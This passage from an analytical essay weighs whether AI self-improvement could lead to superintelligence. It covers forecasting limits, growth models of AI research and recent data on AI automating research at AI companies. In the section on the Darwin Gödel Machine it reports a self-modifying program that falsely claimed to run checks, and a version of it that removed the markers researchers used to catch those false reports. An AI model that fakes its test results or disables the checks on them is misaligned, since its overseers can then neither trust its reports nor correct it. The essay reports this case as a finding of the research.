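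One study suggests that the two-week limit on forecasting may be too low. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead by adjusting the starting conditions they gave GraphCast. But they chose the adjustments by looking at the weather that followed, which no forecaster can do. Tobias Selz and George Craig had found in 2023 that a similar AI model fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. Such a model would make the weather look more predictable than it is, so Vonich and Hakim's result is weak evidence against a two-week limit.

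Politics may have limits of the same kind. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that the same situation can lead to several futures, and that observations are always incomplete and partly wrong. This argument shows that political forecasting has a ceiling, but not how far that ceiling is above human performance, and nobody has measured how long errors in election forecasts take to double.

A system may also be able to influence something it can't predict. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a remark attributed to John von Neumann that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A small push can have a large effect on an unstable process, but controlling the process still requires knowing which push will have the desired effect.

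### When a small advantage matters

Even when a task has little room for improvement, a slightly better performer can gain an advantage if others compete for the same prize. Suppose a trader can bet at even odds on events that the market gives a 50% chance, and correctly judges that the chance is 53%. If the trader stakes 6% of their money on each of 1,000 independent bets, they will typically multiply their money by about six. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are among the first buyers of AI forecasts.

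The article in Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical user could earn. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, made 6% on $100,000 between June and September. Such profits tend to shrink as more traders use similar systems, because their bets move prices closer to the right values.

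The same three percentage points make no difference to someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30%, because they would take it at either 50% or 53%.

A small advantage in persuasion could decide a close election but would rarely change a lopsided one. If both campaigns used equally good AI, their advantages might largely cancel out, whereas a campaign with the only good system would keep its advantage. The size of the advantage would also depend on how many people were willing to talk to an AI at length and how close to voting day they did so.

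The table compares the best human performance with the best that machines have achieved so far, so the room for improvement above human level may be larger than it shows. For weather forecasting, where people have long relied on computers, it shows progress since 1980 instead.

| Task | Measured headroom | What sets the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | None | Perfect play is a draw |
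| Draughts | Very little above Tinsley | Perfect play is a draw |
| Chess | About 800 rating points | Perfect play, probably a draw |
| Go | Large: 60 wins in a row against leading professionals | Perfect play, which nobody knows |
| Predicting protein shapes | Large: accuracy rose from about 40% to 90% | Available data and the accuracy of laboratory measurements |
| Changing opinions in written conversation | About 4 points out of 100 over coached debaters, before the effect fades | How much people can read, and how firmly they hold their views |
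| Persuading people to act against their interests | Not measured | People's resistance |
| Forecasting world events | No reliable lead over professionals yet | Missing information and chance |
| Forecasting daily weather | Four more days than in 1980 | Chaos, perhaps at about two weeks |

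## Can self-improvement keep going?

On many tasks there is room to do far better than the best people, but someone has to find the improvements. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems would do this by improving AI research, and the resulting systems would improve it further. I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" is a fast version of this process. Whether recursive self-improvement could turn an AGI into a superintelligence depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next.

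### The argument step by step

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turns Good's idea into an argument with explicit premises. He distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average person, from AI+, which is more intelligent than any person, and AI++, which is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He argues that people will build AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest prevents this.

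The step from AI to AI+ fills the gap that Good left between a machine of average human intelligence and one more intelligent than any human. It requires a method of making AI that developers can easily extend. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain simulation has a similar problem, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still average. Machine learning is more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this step in the argument looks fairly secure.

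The step from AI+ to AI++ needs a stronger assumption, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the *proportionality thesis*. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows 100-fold in 49 generations. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain stays below 22%. Chalmers considers diminishing gains like these perhaps the most promising objection.

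Calling a system 100 times as intelligent also assumes that intelligence can be measured on a scale. Chalmers therefore gives a version of the argument that needs only one self-improving ability, such as programming. Each system writes a successor that is better at programming, and other abilities improve too if they are correlated with programming ability. This version is easier to test, but it makes superintelligence less certain, because a system could become extraordinarily good at programming without exceeding groups of experts on virtually all tasks.

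A separate possibility is a *speed explosion*, in which AIs become faster without having to become more intelligent. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described it in 1985. Suppose AIs design the computer chips they run on, and doubling the chips' speed takes them two years. On the faster chips they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. All the doublings would fit into four years.

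In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats self-improvement as an investment and asks how much an AI gains by using its thinking to improve its thinking. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. In this chain reaction, *k* is the number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

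Fermi ran the reactor at *k* = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, and without them *k* would have been 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Self-improvement might also have fast and slow parts, since an AI can rewrite software quickly but new chip factories take years to build.

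Yudkowsky describes three broad views of the returns an AI would get:

| Return on improvement | Argument | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| *k* below 1 | Each further gain takes exponentially more computing | Millions of AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one |
| *k* slightly above 1 | The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows about exponentially, and one AI is a small part of it | Growth speeds up gradually, perhaps until the economy doubles within a month to a year |
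| *k* well above 1 | People could never reinvest discoveries in bigger or faster brains, but an AI could | One system improves enormously before it needs new chip factories |

To illustrate the view in the top row, suppose the return on work is the base-10 logarithm of the amount invested. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets back 3. If it adds those 3 to its investment, its return rises to 3.0013 and then barely changes.

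Yudkowsky favours the view in the bottom row, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, although one might expect that if better brains were exponentially harder to reach. He admits this argument is greatly oversimplified. It is also weak evidence about self-improvement, because our ancestors did not use their better brains to design the next ones.

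### Does each step get harder?

Naam thinks self-improvement would stall because designing intelligence gets harder at higher levels. Suppose the difficulty grows as the square of the level, so that a system twice as capable takes four times as much work to design. A team with a capability of 1 builds an AI with a capability of 2. The AI can do twice as much work as the team in the same time, so it can design a successor √2 (about 1.41) times as capable as itself, with a capability of 2.83.

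That successor is 41% better than the AI that designed it. The next system is 19% better than that, at 3.36, and the one after reaches 3.67. Later systems get closer to 4 but never reach it. In the updated version of his post, Naam gives the first two gains as 40% and 19%, and concludes that the AI would at most double its intelligence.

The original post was more pessimistic. In the version quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the AI could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. This is because the successor is set at 1.41 times the team's level, which is about 70% of the AI's level of twice the team's. But the team had already built a system at twice its own level, so an AI with twice the team's ability should design a better successor than that. Gwern adds that the AI could always match its own level by copying itself.

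Copying also undermines the corrected calculation, which assumes that each new system works alone with the same computing power. Each doubling of capability takes four times as much work as the last. A system with twice the capability does twice the work, and doubling the number of copies provides the other factor of two. If the copies work together without losses, capability can keep doubling as long as the number of copies doubles each generation. At the rates Genewein and colleagues give for hardware and investment, computing power doubles about every six months.

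Gwern also rejects Naam's test of whether the AI reaches "escape velocity", because self-improvement that eventually stops can still produce a superintelligence if it stops well above human capability. In Naam's example, self-improvement stops at four times the capability of the whole team that built the first AI.

Naam would reply that the first AI to surpass a person would be far less capable than the many thousands of people who built it, taken together. In this model, if it had half the team's capability, it would design a successor with only 0.35 times the team's capability, which is less than its own. Naam suggests that it would do better to join the team. But four copies could together do twice the team's work and design a successor with 0.71 times the team's capability. Self-improvement by a median-level AGI would therefore depend heavily on having enough copies that know how to do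 AI research.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises broader objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that an intelligence explosion requires fast growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and that its defenders haven't justified this assumption. Good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. For example, keeping up the doubling of chip density now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that a single slow step can hold back a whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in fields such as chess.

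The figure for chips is less discouraging than it seems, because chip density rose more than a millionfold while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. If the researchers' productivity had risen in proportion to chip density, they would have had far more capacity than they needed. The same reasoning applies to Naam's example of Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, yet the time for each doubling has stayed roughly constant. Better chips sped up the engineers' software, but the engineers still worked at the same speed.

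*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that progress in chess can count as linear or exponential, depending on the scale used to measure strength. In the experiments with the board game Hex, each doubling of training computation added about 150 rating points, so exponential growth in computation gave only steady gains in rating. But a 150-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.4, so measured by odds, strength grew faster than computation. For self-improvement, the useful measure is how much more research the better system can do.

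### The standard growth model

Economists avoid measuring intelligence by modelling the efficiency of software. Let *A* be the amount of useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The usual equation comes from work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995 on how ideas drive economic growth. In suitable units, it is

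growth rate of *A* = *L*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*)

where *L* is research effort. The exponent *a* allows for duplicated work. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if *a* is 0.5, they make it only 1.41 times as fast. The exponent *b* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, the same researchers progress half as fast once the software is twice as efficient.

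If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, research effort is proportional to *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* makes the growth rate equal to *A*^(*a* − *b*), so growth speeds up if *a* is larger than *b* and slows down if *a* is smaller. The ratio *a*/*b* is the returns parameter *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Growth therefore speeds up if *r* is above 1.

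Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.8, so *r* is 1.25. When software efficiency doubles, research effort also doubles, but ideas become 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as hard to find. Research therefore progresses 1.15 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. Relative to the first, the doubling times are 1, 0.87, 0.76 and so on, and this infinite series adds up to about 7.7.

If *b* is 1.25 instead, *r* is 0.8. Ideas become 2.38 times as hard to find with each doubling of efficiency, which is more than the extra research effort can offset. Each doubling then takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year:

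| | *r* = 1.25 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth doubling | 7 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |
| All doublings together | 7.7 years | No end | No end |

Tom Davidson calls the accelerating case a "software singularity" and the slowing one a "software fizzle", in a passage that *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes. But even at *r* = 0.8 the software keeps improving, roughly as the fourth power of time, and it is a thousand times as efficient after 25 years. (Estimates of *r* for AI software fall on both sides of 1.)

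Several well-known objections are claims about *a* and *b*. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding more computing power and agents to a problem creates more loss and repetition. In the model, this means *a* is below 1. The essay also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that further progress becomes harder as scientists understand more about intelligence. This means *b* is high. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.8, *r* is 0.75 and growth slows down. Both objections are plausible, but neither rules out acceleration without figures for *a* and *b*.

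*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that this model describes an explosion of efficiency, which gives more AI labour but no more intelligence. The paper treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also research how to make themselves more intelligent. That is reasonable if they can find ways to do it. Otherwise, self-improvement only provides more copies of the same AGI, which help much more with some jobs than with others.

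### How an acceleration would end

In the column for *r* = 1.25, software efficiency would become infinite after 7.7 years, which no real process could achieve. The thirtieth doubling would take less than a week and the fiftieth less than ten hours. Developers would still have to train and test each new system, and they probably couldn't do it that quickly.

The Forethought paper, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the *generation time*. It proves that growth can become infinite within a finite time only if the generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. Generations that take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years. Generations of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their total grows without limit. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, growth can't become infinite within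 a finite time, however large each improvement is.

How long a round of self-improvement takes depends on what is being improved. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but a new pretraining method takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest rounds change only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements soon.

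Suppose *r* is 1.25, the first doubling takes a year, and no doubling can take less than a month. The acceleration then lasts for 18 doublings, or about seven years, by which time the software is 262,000 times as efficient. After that, efficiency doubles every month until something else stops it. This growth would look much like the ideal curve for years before diverging from it.

Many things could eventually limit self-improvement. Even the best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows, and the best neural network may be far from the best possible design. Training data may also lack knowledge that nobody has written down. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that every feedback loop eventually meets a limiting factor. For example, smartphone sales and capabilities grew explosively until the market was saturated in about 2015, and an invasive species spreads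 until it fills its available territory.

These examples are good evidence that growth ends, but they don't show where. A smartphone maker can count its possible customers, but nobody knows how much better AI software could become. Genewein and colleagues also expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. They say nobody knows where it would level off.

A short burst could still end far above human level. After ten doublings of software efficiency, a company that could run 20,000 copies of an AGI could run about 20 million, or give each of the 20,000 about 1,000 times as much computation. The chess computer Belle initially gained nearly 80 rating points with each doubling of computing power. At that rate, ten doublings would add nearly 800 points, about as much as Stockfish's lead over Magnus Carlsen. Gains may be smaller in other tasks, but nothing in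 the model makes growth stop near human level.

Self-improvement could also matter even if research did not keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and never sped it up again, a decade of progress would take one year.

### When thinking has to wait for experiments

The basic model includes only thinking, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training AI systems. A million brilliant researchers might achieve little if they had to share one small computer. The effect of this bottleneck depends on how well additional thinking can replace experiments.

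Let *T* be the amount of thinking and *E* the amount of experimentation, with both starting at 1 and equally important at first. The table shows how much total research effort rises if *T* increases and *E* doesn't:

| Can thinking replace experiments? | Research effort | With 100 times as much thinking | With a million times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely | (*T* + *E*)/2 | 50.5 times | About 500,000 times |
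| Fairly well | √(*T* × *E*) | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Poorly | 2/(1/*T* + 1/*E*) | 1.98 times | Just under 2 times |
| Not at all | The smaller of *T* and *E* | No change | No change |

Progress that accelerates in the basic model can slow down if thinking is an imperfect substitute for experiments. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.8, the basic model gives *r* = 1.25. If thinking replaces experiments only "fairly well", research effort grows as the square root of *A*, which halves the effective value of *a* and lowers *r* to 0.625. If thinking replaces experiments poorly, research effort can never double, however efficient the software becomes.

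Better researchers can probably make do with fewer experiments, because they choose more useful ones, catch mistakes before running them and learn more from the results. They can also test many ideas on small models. But some ideas work on a small model and fail on a large one, and it may be impossible to predict which ones by thinking alone.

More efficient software could also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If researchers can train a test model with half the computing power, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. The amount of thinking and the number of experiments then grow together, and progress accelerates again. This doesn't help if researchers have to test their ideas on the newest and largest models, and those models keep using all the available chips.

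Experiments and AI researchers also need the same chips. Suppose a company splits its chips evenly between them, and thinking is a poor substitute for experiments. If the AI researchers become 100 times as efficient, the best split is about 9% of chips for thinking and 91% for experiments. With that split, research effort rises 3.3-fold, compared with 1.98-fold if the company keeps the even split. Even if thinking required no chips, research effort would rise only fourfold. If more capable AI researchers need more chips each, the company has fewer left for experiments. Its customers also want to use the chips.

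These examples assume a fixed number of chips. A growing supply can keep research going even when *r* is below 1. In the basic model without experiments, software efficiency eventually doubles *r*/(1 − *r*) times for each doubling of the chip supply. At *r* = 0.8, that is four doublings, so if the number of chips doubled every year, software efficiency would eventually double every three months. If people did the research instead and their number doubled every year, efficiency would double only every 15 months.

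In Fermi's reactor, the immediate neutrons could not sustain the reaction alone, but the reaction grew once the delayed neutrons were added. Similarly, an AI that couldn't sustain its own acceleration through software alone might still improve quickly as long as people or machines kept building chip factories.

### Can a machine prove that its successor is better?

A self-improving system has to tell good changes from bad ones. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the *Gödel machine*, a program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is worthwhile. It starts with axioms that describe its own code, its computer, its surroundings and its goal. While one part of the program works on its tasks, another searches for a proof that a rewrite would achieve more than keeping the current code and continuing to search. The program can rewrite any part of itself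 this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

Chalmers mentions the Gödel machine as a theoretical example of a system that could improve itself from below the human level, but notes large practical obstacles. The main one is that useful proofs would be extremely hard to find. To prove that a new language model will design better medicines, the machine would need axioms that describe chemistry, patients and the model's behaviour precisely enough. Gödel's theorem also means that the machine might never justify some good changes.

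A machine that acts only on what it can prove would also have trouble approving a successor that works the same way and uses the same axioms. The machine can't check every decision its successor will make, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever these axioms prove is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent set of such axioms can't give this guarantee, because the axioms can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements they already prove. The machine could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013.

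These theorems limit how certain a machine can be that its successor is better, but it can build a better one without being certain. AI companies train and test a new model without first proving that it will be better than the old one.

In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues applied this approach to a program they called the *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It repeatedly rewrote its own code, tested the new versions on programming tasks and built on the promising ones. Its score on one set of tasks rose from 20% to 50%, although the language model inside it stayed the same. But tests can go wrong in ways that proofs can't. The program sometimes falsely reported running checks. When the researchers asked it to fix this, one version removed the markers they used to detect the false reports.

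### Judging work beyond your own ability

Testing becomes harder as the remaining improvements become rarer. Suppose 10% of the changes an AI proposes are real improvements, and its test correctly judges 90% of the good changes and 90% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts 90 of the 100 good ones and 90 of the 900 bad ones, so half of the accepted changes are bad. If only 1% of the proposals are good, it accepts nine good changes and 99 bad ones. The AI would then get worse if each bad change did as much harm as each good one did good.

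More testing can solve this if the tests' mistakes are independent. With three independent tests, the AI would accept about seven good changes and one bad one. But tests, like copies of one model, can all miss the same flaw, especially when the evaluator doesn't understand the work well enough to spot it.

An evaluator can be less capable than the system it judges. A beginner can't tell why a grandmaster's move is good, but can see who wins the game. The proof assistant Lean can check a proof that no person understands, and timing two programs shows which is faster. Self-improvement can therefore continue well beyond human ability on tasks with clear results, provided that the results measure what people want.

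For many other tasks, nobody has such a test. A new economic policy may take years to show its effects, and other events may hide them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may plateau where no such check exists. A system might then be no better than people at some kinds of work, even with unlimited computing power. Each generation also takes longer if developers have to wait for real results.

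People could use the latest trusted AI to evaluate its successor, then use that successor to evaluate the next one. This would keep the evaluator close to the level of the system it evaluates. But an error that one generation missed could pass to all later ones, so it would help to check the systems against real results from time to time.

A high score can also be misleading if the test measures very little. Suppose developers measure reliability by the average time between mistakes on office tasks. If a system stops making mistakes, this time becomes infinite, but the system has only reached 100% accuracy on those tasks. It may still be unable to learn a new job or have an original idea.

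### Finding a better design without finding the best

Complexity theory contributes less to this question than Naam implies. His square law is an analogy with chemistry, and nobody has proved how the work of designing a system grows with the system's intelligence. Such a proof would need a definition of intelligence and a list of the designs allowed.

Finding the *best* design is probably intractable even for simple systems. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that deciding whether a neural network with only three neurons can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. Developers still train networks with billions of adjustable settings by starting with random settings and making many small changes, each of which tends to reduce the errors a little. As with Helsgaun's tour of Sweden, they can use the result without knowing whether a better one exists.

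Route planning shows how long a series of improvements can be. A simple method for the travelling-salesman problem repeatedly removes two roads from a tour and reconnects the pieces the other way, as long as this shortens the tour. Theorists have constructed maps on which this method can make exponentially many improvements before it can't shorten the tour any further. Finding the shortest tour is hard, but that doesn't prevent any of these steps.

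The steps can be very small, though, so a tour may get shorter a billion times and still end up only slightly shorter. AI research could likewise produce a long series of better designs that add little. The hardness theorems neither rule this out nor predict it, because they don't give a value for *r*.

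## Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI systems now do much of the day-to-day work at the companies that build them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report by a Georgetown University research centre on a July 2025 workshop, says that some observers expect this to lead to full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published much more data, but most of it measures work done, such as code written or hours that agents ran, whereas the feedback loop depends on how much faster the models improve.

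### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company thinks the new figure may be too low, because its method misses some of Claude's lines and counts automatically generated code as not written by Claude. But the share is measured in lines, so a line that fixes a button counts as much as one that changes how a model learns.

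Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover the rest of the research. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that it rates tasks on a scale designed by the research institute Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no person in the loop). In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, where leading means doing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. It at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work, which means doing large chunks under close direction. No area reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so they would be too high if Claude tends to overrate its own contribution.

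Even a correct rating doesn't directly measure speed. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, people would finish the same work in 74% of the time, which is 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal and made the measurements itself. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's next goal,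 set for March 2028, is an automated researcher.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. The figure measures how long the agents run, not how much useful research they produce, as The Rundown AI points out, although Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of research output.

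The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. Willison notes that spending rose steeply in late July and guesses that this was when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The higher spending suggests researchers find the agents useful, but it could also mean the new model uses more computing for the same job.

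### Easy gains and hard ones

Anthropic gives each new model the same program, which trains a small AI, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. The faster program has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, and cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

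A competition to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible is a harder test, because people have already optimised the program heavily. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, estimated that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work. The estimate is very uncertain, but it implies about 5,600 hours for the whole 33-fold gain, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person.

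METR then let six AI models try to improve a record-setting version from March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000. METR estimates that people would have gained about 4% for that money. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The same kind of system can therefore look superhuman on a program nobody has optimised and weak on one that experts have worked on for years.

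Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot takes only the low-hanging fruit, its early speed is a poor guide to how much it will pick in total. Similarly, if 100 improvements to a program remain and an agent can find only 30 of them, it might find all 30 in a day. People would still have to find the other 70, even though the agent's pace on that day would suggest that it could finish the job within a week.

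Research also requires deciding what to try next. Anthropic looked for moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with what the researcher did. In 129 such cases, it rated the suggestion from November 2025's best model better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence of improvement, but because those cases were selected for the researchers' mistakes, Claude's judgement could still be worse than theirs overall.

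The most complete project that Anthropic describes is an AI safety study of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of a performance gap that it closed. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, with computing that cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

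Other evidence is mixed too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews *system cards*, the reports that companies publish with new models. According to the cards for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but solve few complex debugging problems. The paper also cites Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in choosing ideas and in carrying them out.

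### More code and faster progress

Anthropic has published three very different estimates of how much AI helps. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In March, it surveyed 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. In August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

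Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment, METR found that experienced programmers took about 19% longer with AI tools but thought the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the same bias could affect a survey in 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an Anthropic risk report from February, raises this problem with staff surveys. It also objects that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research.

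The three estimates could all be roughly right, because they measure different things. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 40 spent writing code, 40 waiting for experiments and 20 deciding what to do and checking the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the coding takes five days and the whole project takes 65, so the project is about 1.5 times as fast.

Anthropic has already run into bottlenecks of this kind. Its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and its staff have many more ideas than they can pursue. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, but it also had much more computing power than in 2025. With a fixed number of chips, running twice as many experiments would mean halving their average size.

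Some of the additional work is also worth less than the work people did before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic cites them as an example of work that otherwise wouldn't have happened. If nobody would have spent four years on them, the company gained less than four years of useful work.

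The results of research are better evidence of a speedup than the amount of work done, and they have been improving faster than before. Anthropic notes that the length of task AI can complete now doubles about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. But the companies' other resources were also growing quickly, so faster progress alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

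### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in staff or chips. Automating all the research would not guarantee this, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor, but this could happen without self-sustaining acceleration.

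The condition for such an acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

1. *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.
2. The proportional rise in research effort from a slightly more capable model.
3. The rise in capability from more efficient software.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. They set *r* at 1 because software efficiency and research effort each seem to have roughly tripled every year. They estimated the third number by comparing models trained with different amounts of computing. A tenfold increase in computing goes with about 15 more points on the index, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm. They assume that more efficient software has the same effect as more computing. The second number therefore has to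 exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If research has since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the average gain is 9% per point. If research has sped up less than twofold, as Anthropic's August statement suggests, the gain is below 4.5% per point. An average gain of 15% would require research to have become about nine times as productive. On these figures, AI research is speeding itself up, but by much less than it would need to sustain an acceleration.

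But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If research had become twice as productive, with the whole gain coming in the last four points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their paper also suggests a way to estimate the second number without surveys. It equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents, multiplied by a measure of how well a more capable model can stand in for additional copies. Older estimates put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3, so a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running agents to reach the threshold of 0.15.

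No company has published this share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments, although OpenAI reported in July that the part of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Even the 9% gain from the staff survey would imply a share of roughly 30% to 60%. So either the survey answers are too high or the older estimates, based on work from 2023, no longer hold.

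### How well does anyone know *r*?

The 15% threshold depends on *r*, which depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates by Anson Ho and colleagues, Parker Whitfill and colleagues, and Hans Gundlach and colleagues, and a newer one by Ho alone. The table shows what each implies if research effort triples every year and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

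| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied *r* | Research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, small models) | 0.37 | 42% more |
| 2.5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% more |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 1 | 15% more |
| 3.5 times (Whitfill and colleagues) | 1.14 | 13% more |
| 10 times (Ho) | 2.1 | 7% more |

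If the highest estimate is right, the 9% from the staff survey would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But that estimate doesn't fit well with the rest of the calculation. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year and training compute grew four- to fivefold, as it has since 2010, models should gain about 25 points a year. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026, or about 12 a year. If efficiency grew threefold a year instead, the expected gain would be about 17 points a year, which is closer.

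The assumption that research effort triples every year is also uncertain. If companies now use far more AI in research, effort may be growing faster than that. The same progress would then imply a lower *r* and a higher threshold.

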